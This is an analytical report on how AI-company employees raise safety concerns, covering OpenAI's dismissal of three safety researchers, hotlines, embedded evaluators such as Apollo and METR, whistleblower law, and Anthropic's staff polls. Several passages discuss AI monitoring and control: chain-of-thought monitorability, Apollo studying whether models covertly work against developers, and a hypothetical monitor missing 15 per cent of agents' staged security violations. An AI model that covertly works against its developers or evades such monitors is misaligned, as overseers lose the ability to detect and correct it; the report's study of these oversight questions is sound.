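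Aschenbrenner gave his own account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and after a serious security incident he sent it to some board members. He said OpenAI gave him an official warning for this. The company later fired him over a different document, a set of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. He said he had checked it for sensitive material and that sharing such drafts was normal at the time. He also said OpenAI had told him that the memo to the board was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him another warning.

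OpenAI said that the concerns he raised, including to the board, did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

Aschenbrenner acknowledged sharing a document outside the company. But an employer can punish a real breach of the rules more harshly because it considers the employee a nuisance. OpenAI has not published how it treated other employees who sent similar drafts to outsiders, so it is unclear whether that happened here.

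### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three more safety researchers around 1 October 2026. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He was also the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni tested models for misalignment and was involved in the same investigation. Jasmine Wang co-led the programme that produces safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

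All three had been outspoken. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes posts in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be able to say so.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the most detailed account of what led to the dismissals. Over the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed new model designs that might reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with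 Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it.

METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs from the Hugging Face attack. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Korbak had also complained internally that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

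On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later the company called the three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

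On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied being the source of the story. They said it had in fact undermined their work on an agreement between companies. They also gave their own versions of events:

- **Korbak** wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while he worked on it. He had tried to follow them as they stood. In a separate post quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models.
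- **Balesni** said he had kept his managers informed and understood that senior people supported his work. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said that the company accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property.
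- **Wang** said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it never did. She then opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

In the letter, the researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

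OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in the letter. It gave no details of the breach, saying it generally keeps individual employment matters private. It also said it does not fire people for raising concerns and is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. An OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

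An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email. Wang says OpenAI gave that access as the reason for dismissing her, so the public has no explanation for her dismissal.

The evidence is mixed on why OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The company had a real secret to protect, and disappearing messages prevent an investigator from checking what someone shared. According to the researchers, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower AI development, so criticism alone does not get everyone fired. But the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and Korbak says disappearing messages are standard security practice in Silicon Valley. All three had pushed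 for safety measures that could restrict OpenAI's work. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these statements. An independent reviewer with access to the investigation file could do much better, particularly by checking whether OpenAI had punished other employees for using Signal.

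### What happened afterwards

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They requested answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

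The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If colleagues heard about that exchange, they would have had reason to think speaking up was futile, even if nobody punished the two employees.

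On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its safety work from inside the company. This partly addressed the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to shut outsiders out. But Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that the assessors have no access to the company's Slack and face limits on whom they can talk to, although Altman had promised them employee-like access. All three former researchers criticised the arrangement as a retreat from that promise.

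If someone who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee with a concern who isn't on the list therefore can't approach them discreetly. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work.

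California sued OpenAI in the same week. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state still has to prove this.

### Why unclear rules silence people

The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Colleagues saw the company fire three well-known critics but did not learn exactly what the three had done wrong, so they could not tell from this whether the accusations were a pretext.

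Suppose an engineer wants to tell METR about a flawed test. On a common scale, she rates the harm of losing her job at 100 and the value of a chance to get the test fixed at 5, so she will speak only if she thinks the risk of dismissal is below 5 per cent. If the three people OpenAI fired had leaked real secrets, as OpenAI says, she would put her own risk at 1 per cent, since she doesn't intend to share any. If OpenAI had fired them for talking too freely to outsiders, she would put it at 20 per cent. She considers the two accounts equally likely, so her estimate is the average, 10.5 per cent, and she stays silent. She would need to be about 79 per cent sure of OpenAI's account before she spoke.

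Morrison and Milliken describe how staff can come to believe that their company punishes dissent. If someone disagrees with management and then misses an expected promotion, some colleagues will decide that the disagreement was the reason. As people repeat the story, the belief can become widespread, even if the two events were unrelated.

A clear rule would make the engineer's decision easier without revealing anything about the three researchers. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to such a rule. The company has told employees they should share information with METR's staff, except in certain categories such as model architectures. An engineer there can be fairly confident that reporting a flawed test is safe, provided she leaves out how the model is built. With a vague rule, cautious employees will avoid many conversations that the company would have allowed.

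Giving a specific reason for a firing can also embarrass a company. Zvi argues that OpenAI looked worse in 2024 because Aschenbrenner could say exactly which action had got him fired, and suggests this may have influenced how OpenAI handled the later dismissals. Privacy and the risk of a lawsuit are more ordinary reasons to say little about individuals, but neither prevents a company from publishing its rules.

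### Evidence that staff have gone quiet

There is little direct evidence of a chilling effect at OpenAI. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. He probably does hear from them, but he is a party to the dispute, and people who contact a fired colleague are likely to be among the most upset. OpenAI, which also has a stake in the dispute, says that spirited and highly critical debates about safety happen there every day. Zvi noted that no current employees had commented publicly. They may have been afraid, or they may have thought it improper to discuss a personnel matter.

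Fear of dismissal may also change whom employees talk to. In November more than two dozen sources told Axios about alarming behaviour by unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the dismissals did not silence everyone. But an employee who fears being dismissed next might well prefer talking anonymously to a reporter over sending METR a signed message. In that case, the dismissals would have led to more leaks while the company heard less from its own staff.

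OpenAI could check its records for such a change by counting how many employees raised safety objections in launch reviews, or contacted outside assessors, in the three months before and the three months after the dismissals. A fall would not prove that people were afraid, because the pauses in training that autumn also gave them less to object to. A sharper fall among staff who had worked with the three researchers than among others on similar projects would be stronger evidence of fear.

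## The channels a safety concern can take

An employee who decides to raise a safety concern has to choose whom to tell. Her manager understands the work but may have promised a launch date. A regulator or reporter has no launch date to meet but may need weeks to understand her concern.

Most people first raise a concern inside the company. In 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, reported that three quarters of the whistleblowers it had rewarded had first raised the problem internally, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. The true share is probably higher, because people whose companies fixed the problem had no reason to contact the SEC.

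### Managers and safety teams

A manager can act within minutes. If an engineer reports that an agent has reached a forbidden website, the manager may be able to stop the run, or may know that another team approved the access. The manager usually decides alone whether to investigate, and doesn't have to give the engineer a formal reply. The concern can stall because the manager is busy, or because passing it on would mean telling their own boss that the project is late. A post in an internal chat reaches more people, including some who may have seen the same problem, but each may leave it for someone else to answer.

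Safety teams have more expertise and less of a stake in the launch date. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works largely from reports that other staff write, so an engineer's concern may not reach the group if those staff leave it out. The group can only advise leadership, though the engineer can ask for a summary of its recommendations.

### The compliance hotline

A hotline suits people who distrust their managers or want to stay anonymous. In October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first leading AI developer to publish its internal reporting policy. It has since replaced that three-page policy with a 13-page one, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) compares the two. AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish such policies, had sent OpenAI criticisms of the first version, though OpenAI said it was already working on a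 revision.

OpenAI's 2024 policy gave employees and contractors an anonymous two-way channel, so an investigator could ask follow-up questions without learning who had reported the problem. But the legal team controlled the system, OpenAI did not promise a reply, and employees could not tell what would trigger an independent investigation.

Under the 2026 policy, a compliance team coordinates the reports. It must acknowledge each one within two business days and give an update within 30 days. The policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, such as a violation of the Preparedness Framework or a gap in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Subject experts and senior leaders review these concerns, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may too.

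AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly followed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. The remaining gaps matter most when a report displeases someone powerful. OpenAI has not explained how independent the compliance team is from the lawyers and executives, or whether the subject experts come from outside the company. The policy also has no appeals process. OpenAI promises to check on people who file reports 30 to 45 days after closing a case, but only if the case was about retaliation, discrimination or harassment. If an engineer reported a safety flaw and her boss then moved her off a project, she would presumably have to file a second report.

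Some employees would not use even a well-designed hotline. Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected subtle consequences for using official channels, and another felt uncomfortable even asking about those channels. A former insider said managers automatically found out who had taken the training on internal reporting, a problem a company could easily solve by making everyone take it. AIWI does not give numbers for any of this, so it is better evidence of what deters people than of how many are deterred.

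Few hotline reports do not necessarily mean that a company has few problems. A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Reporting may have helped them catch problems early, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

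### When lawyers run the channel

Company lawyers are an obvious choice to handle complaints because they know how to interview witnesses and preserve documents, but they may also have to defend the company against the person who complained. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, warns in a passage that AIWI quotes that these lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no obligation to pass complaints to the government.

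For example, an engineer might report that the safety tests on a released model were faulty. A dated memo from the company's lawyers agreeing with her would protect her if the company later called her incompetent, but it would also help any customer who sued over the model, so the lawyers have a reason not to write it. They can often keep their discussions out of court under attorney-client privilege, and OpenAI's policy contains no promise to waive it, so if the company fired her, she might never see what they had said about her report.

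A separate compliance team reduces this conflict only if it can investigate without the lawyers' permission. AIWI advises employees to consult an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues showing that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not show that reporting internally is riskier, because if nine in ten whistleblowers report internally, they would make up about nine in ten of the cases even if every route were equally risky.

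The companies have good reasons to keep some reports confidential. An engineer's evidence might include the training method for an unreleased model or an unfixed security flaw. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because they could expose trade secrets. Executives also worry about letting staff leak freely under the guise of whistleblowing, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

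These are reasonable objections to protecting people who publish company documents. They apply less to confidential reports to a regulator, and hardly at all to publishing a company's reporting policy, which describes procedures and contains no technology. Even so, an AI company that AIWI has not named sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to have these policies published.

### What the developers publish

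Two organisations rate how open companies are about their reporting systems. AIWI uses three levels. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy and a contact address. Level 1 requires the company to disclose the policy itself, including who is protected, who investigates, the deadlines and any appeals process. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and the share of whistleblowers who later left the company.

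The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, records which documents each company has published and whether the company answered 16 survey questions about its system.

| Company | What the institute found in July 2025 | AIWI Level 1: policy public? | AIWI Level 2: outcomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The full policy, a public reporting line and answers to all 16 questions | Yes | No |
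| Anthropic | A commitment in its safety framework and a comment on progress | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | The code of conduct of its parent company, Alphabet | No | No |
| Meta | A code of conduct that refers to the policy, a reporting line and a full harassment policy | No | No |
| xAI | Answers to all 16 questions | No | No |

Anthropic's rating from AIWI may be out of date. By January 2026, AIWI was reporting elsewhere that Anthropic had released a policy on violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. This policy covers less than OpenAI's does, and it may not help an Anthropic engineer who thinks a project is dangerous but allowed by the framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies at that point, so a job applicant couldn't check whether they were good.

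OpenAI's "yes" for Level 1 is generous, because AIWI's description of that level includes enforceable rights, guarantees of independence and an appeals process, which AIWI itself found missing or unclear in OpenAI's policy. None of the companies reaches Level 2, although many ordinary businesses publish this kind of information. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

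The institute also grades companies on overall safety. In its July 2026 index, Anthropic received a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. These grades combine 37 indicators, so they don't show which company has the best hotline. xAI, which had answered all the whistleblowing questions a year earlier, did not respond to the 2026 survey.

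### The board committee

A board can overrule executives, so it is the natural place to take a complaint about them. But directors are not at the company every day, and they depend heavily on what management tells them. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy that lets an employee who disagrees with the outcome of her report take it to the Safety and Security Committee herself. She could still write to a director, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did, but he says OpenAI gave him a warning for it.

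Transluce, a non-profit research lab that agreed in November 2026 to assess some of OpenAI's safety tests in a six-week project, has a better documented way to reach the board than OpenAI's permanent employees do. It can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, and will give the committee an unredacted copy of its findings.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers. It had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. It reported their findings "where possible and relevant".

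Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company for weeks or months. They can examine training records, internal tests and unreleased models. They can also talk to staff, so an employee may be able to raise a safety concern with someone who understands the technology and doesn't work for her boss.

OpenAI announced agreements with four such evaluators on 16 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ considerably:

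| Evaluator | What it will study | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions of the model and records from that run; METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits |
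| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to monitor and debug them | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the agreements. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff. It approves each participant and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the project and will publish a list of what OpenAI granted and refused. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models, which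 are the models that most worry some employees.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides whom Apollo may talk to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

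Apollo can publish an employee's claim only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If an engineer says that her team ignored an alert, for example, the evidence could be logs that show the alert but no response.

The rule makes it less likely that Apollo will publish a misunderstanding or an angry employee's exaggeration. But to request an attestation, Apollo would presumably have to tell OpenAI what it had heard. If only four approved employees knew about the alert, OpenAI could probably guess who had mentioned it. An engineer who understands this may decide to discuss only what is already in the logs.

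Critics have focused on how far this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, in a footnote to its announcement, acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) NPR reported that Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, thought only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees at all. She argued that staff tell evaluators what they are missing.

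The Hugging Face investigation supports her point. The outside researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they admitted the agents had much worse judgement than people. An employee who remembers which night something odd happened could save them days of searching.

Zvi noted that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious omission for would-be whistleblowers, because a broken promise is the kind of thing an employee might report. Zvi also thought Goodfire's project looked like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, argued with two co-authors in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that companies under voluntary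 oversight share only what they want to. The article appeared shortly after OpenAI's October dismissals.

The agreements also have defenders, including some of the same people. Zvi called the evaluators credible and the investigations valuable, and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, though OpenAI did have some political reasons. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact that AI companies signed in September, according to ITPro. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A narrow project can also answer its one question well, and Transluce expects broader access in a follow-up assessment in early 2027. It would be unfair to judge the whole idea by a first pilot, but OpenAI should not describe the pilot as fulfilling Altman's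 promise.

### Regulators and the law

A regulator can demand documents that neither a reporter nor an invited evaluator could get. But it may lack the technical staff to understand an employee's complaint, and may be unable to tell her how it is responding. The law also protects her only if she, her concern and the person she tells all fit its definitions.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, protects certain employees who take safety concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it, and inform officers and directors of reports every quarter. AIWI found no commitment to the monthly updates or the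 quarterly briefings in OpenAI's 2026 policy, though OpenAI may do both in practice.

SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes safety testers but not contractors, and it may not include a product engineer who happens to see an alarming log. According to Transformer, SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, defined covered employees more broadly. OpenAI appears to let all its employees use the anonymous channel, but a company can't extend the law's protection to people outside the definition.

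The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model or a model escaping its developer's control.

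Many worrying decisions fall outside this definition. Suppose a company cancels a two-week test because a rival has just launched a better model. No law required the test, and the company had never publicly promised it. An engineer thinks the model will help fraudsters cheat thousands of pensioners, but each fraud would be a separate incident with losses far below $1 billion. The decision may be dangerous but lawful, and SB 53 would probably not protect her for reporting it. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, told Transformer that dangers such as AI persuasion could be hard to fit into laws about public health.

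In the European Union, the AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblowing directive to violations of the Act. The directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors and job applicants, as long as they learned of the violation through their work. A company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. In November 2025 the EU launched a confidential online tool for reporting violations of the Act. A report must concern a breach of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk could be a breach.

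The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support. As introduced, the bill would cover a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if nobody had broken a law. That would close much of the gap in SB 53. Congress had not passed the bill by January 2026, and according to Transformer, it was unlikely to pass soon because the Trump administration was more interested in stopping states from regulating AI.

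Older laws may help in some cases. If a company told investors that a safeguard worked when its engineers knew otherwise, an employee might be able to report this as a financial matter. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have already reported to the SEC, so the Act would not protect an employee who had told only her manager.

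### The press

A reporter can make an employee's concern public within days, and company executives can't order the reporter to drop it. The newsroom investigates, usually by looking for a second source or a document. The reporter doesn't owe the employee a result, and the story may stall because nobody will confirm it or because the only document would identify the employee.

The press is usually a last resort. A journalist who worked on Edward Snowden's documents wrote in Transformer that almost all the whistleblowers he had dealt with had already tried an official channel and failed. Journalists don't meet the people whose official complaints succeeded, so his experience can't show how often those channels work.

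Legal protection is weakest for employees who take a concern to the press or the public. SB 53 does not include reporters among the people to whom an employee may safely disclose information. The EU directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, for example if the employee reported the breach first and nobody took appropriate action, or if the public is in imminent danger. A company can also enforce a contract after the story is published. Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her book about the company.

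### One concern through two channels

A hypothetical engineer at OpenAI tests a monitor that is supposed to catch agents breaking security rules. It misses 30 of her 200 staged attempts, or 15 per cent, but the draft safety case for a new model gives a miss rate of 2 per cent. Thousands of colleagues will start using the model in 21 days. Her manager has told her that her attempts were unrealistic.

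She could use the hotline, where her report has to get through several steps:

1. She has to decide that this is a safety concern and not just a technical disagreement with her manager.
2. The compliance team acknowledges the report within two business days, but someone there has to see why the difference between 2 and 15 per cent matters.
3. The experts who review it may include people who built the monitor. They may defend it too readily, or they may be right that her attempts were unrealistic.
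4. If the experts agree with her, they have to convince the leader who approves internal use.
5. All this has to happen within 21 days. OpenAI could meet its 30-day deadline for an update and still send it nine days after people had started using the model.

She could instead approach Apollo's assessors, whose project includes the question of whether OpenAI would detect a model working against it:

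1. The new model has to be one of those that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo study.
2. She has to be on the list of approved employees, or she can't discuss the problem with the assessors without OpenAI finding out.
3. The assessors need her 200 transcripts or the means to repeat the test, and OpenAI can refuse some requests on security grounds.
4. To publish the result, Apollo needs its own evidence or an attestation from OpenAI.
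5. Apollo's project lasts four months, so its report will probably come too late to affect the launch. The assessors could warn OpenAI sooner, but leadership would still decide whether to delay.

If the concern had an 80 per cent chance of getting through each of the five steps, its chance of getting through all five would be 0.8^5, or 33 per cent. If the two channels failed independently, using both would raise the chance that at least one succeeded to 55 per cent. The real improvement would be smaller, because the same executive might reject the concern both times. OpenAI could make the hotline more useful by requiring an answer to every open safety report before the launch it concerns.

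## Staff opinion as evidence in a company's own risk assessments

A company sometimes asks employees for their opinions and uses the answers to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework. The answers then serve as a measurement of the model, much like a test score.

Anthropic has polled its staff about whether its models could do the work of its researchers. Such a model might speed up AI development so much that the company could no longer assess the risks in time. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". The company's researchers are well placed to judge this because they know the job and use each model before its release.

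### Three polls in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic reports the polls in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* already listed an internal survey, but staff opinion became more important once models scored too well on the automated tests for those tests to rule out danger. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores the company had set as limits, so the company also relied on a survey and on people's impressions of the model.

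The 18 people in that survey each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. Most were among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included staff who were not heavy users. The company also asked about the near future, when better scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and memory) might make the same model more capable.

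| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| People polled | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| How Anthropic chose them | Mostly from the top 30 Claude Code users | Included general research and infrastructure staff | Not stated with the results |
| Question | Could it completely automate a junior researcher? | Could it replace an entry-level researcher after three months of better scaffolding and tools? | Could it replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, now or after three months of work on scaffolding? |
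| First answers | None said yes; two called it nearly a full replacement, with caveats | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible | 1 already possible; 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months |
| Follow-up | None reported | Only with the five who said likely or already possible | None |
| Published result | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 | The first answers |
| Weight in the judgement | One input beside tests and impressions | The main basis | Supporting evidence |

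Several of the five people who thought Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic therefore had reason to question them, and it contacted all five. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then stated that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

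That was not quite accurate, because one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied on the same poll, and METR's original review of the report's argument objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and dropped the objection from an updated version of its review.

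For Mythos Preview, Anthropic suspected that fewer respondents would answer yes if it talked to them, but it didn't talk to them. Its threshold had also changed, and a model now had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. A poll about entry-level jobs no longer matched this threshold, because a model might be able to replace junior staff but not their managers.

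Two later system cards have no separate heading for a staff survey. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 instead lists examples of the model's mistakes and its use inside the company, along with internal measures of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a similar section on acceleration, which may still draw on what employees report. It concludes that Opus 5 is "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers".

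### What a result of 0 out of 16 can show

Suppose a share p of all similar employees would say yes. If Anthropic chose 16 of them at random, the chance that none would say yes is (1 − p)^16. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^16 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

Even if all 16 people in a random sample said no, the result would be compatible with up to about 17 per cent of similar staff saying yes. This upper limit is 18 per cent if only the 15 people who directly answered no in the end are counted, and about 55 per cent using the first answers, when 5 of the 16 said yes. The follow-up conversations therefore affected the result far more than the one missing answer did.

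A larger poll would narrow the range. To bring the upper bound down to 5 per cent, Anthropic would need 59 randomly chosen employees who all said no, and for 1 per cent, 299.

None of these bounds strictly applies, because Anthropic did not choose respondents at random. Employees' estimates of their own productivity show how much the choice can matter. The heavy users polled about Opus 4.5 reported an average gain of 220 per cent, while the broader group polled about Opus 4.6, a stronger model on most of the research tests, reported 152 per cent. Anthropic noted that its earlier surveys had focused on "superusers".

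The bound also describes only what employees think, and they could all be wrong about the model. The answer options made such an error harder to detect. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most sceptical option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, Anthropic would still have reported 0 out of 16.

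METR considered the gap between the answers of 0 and 50 per cent a significant problem and the small sample a minor one. I think that ranking is right, since asking 300 people the same question would leave the same gap. METR recommended adding an answer for a chance below 1 per cent, or letting people give any percentage.

### Following up only the yes answers

Questioning only the people who said yes can correct mistaken yes answers but not mistaken no answers. Suppose a company polls 20 employees, of whom 5 think the model can replace a researcher and 15 don't. One in five people in each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. The first count is 7 yes answers, 4 of them genuine and 3 mistaken. If the company questions those 7 again, the count falls to 4 instead of the true figure of 5, because it never questions the person who mistakenly said no.

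In this example, the follow-up still makes the count more accurate. But it can never raise the count, which is a problem because people assessing safety should be particularly careful not to miss a danger. Anthropic could solve this by questioning everyone again, or a random sample from each side.

People may also feel more pressure in a conversation than in a questionnaire. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, though it had seen only summaries of what they said. The follow-up shows that the people running the survey could tell who had given which answer, so an employee might say no in the next poll to avoid having to explain herself.

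The wording of the questionnaire may have encouraged staff to answer no. They read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs into the decision about the threshold. The most important question was in a table introduced as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing could lead staff to understate what the model could do, but rated it a minor issue.

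Employees also have an interest in the result. Those who own shares may benefit from a quick release, and researchers may not like to think that a model could do their job, so both groups might understate the model's abilities. Other interests could lead employees to overstate them. A researcher who wants stricter safeguards might exaggerate what the model can do, and one who helped to build it might be too impressed by it. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, but a poll that lets people explain their answers gives at least some chance of noticing these biases.

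METR also doubted that even honest employees could judge these questions well. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's own estimates. It especially doubted that employees could predict what better scaffolding would do for a model they had used only briefly.

### Why ask staff at all

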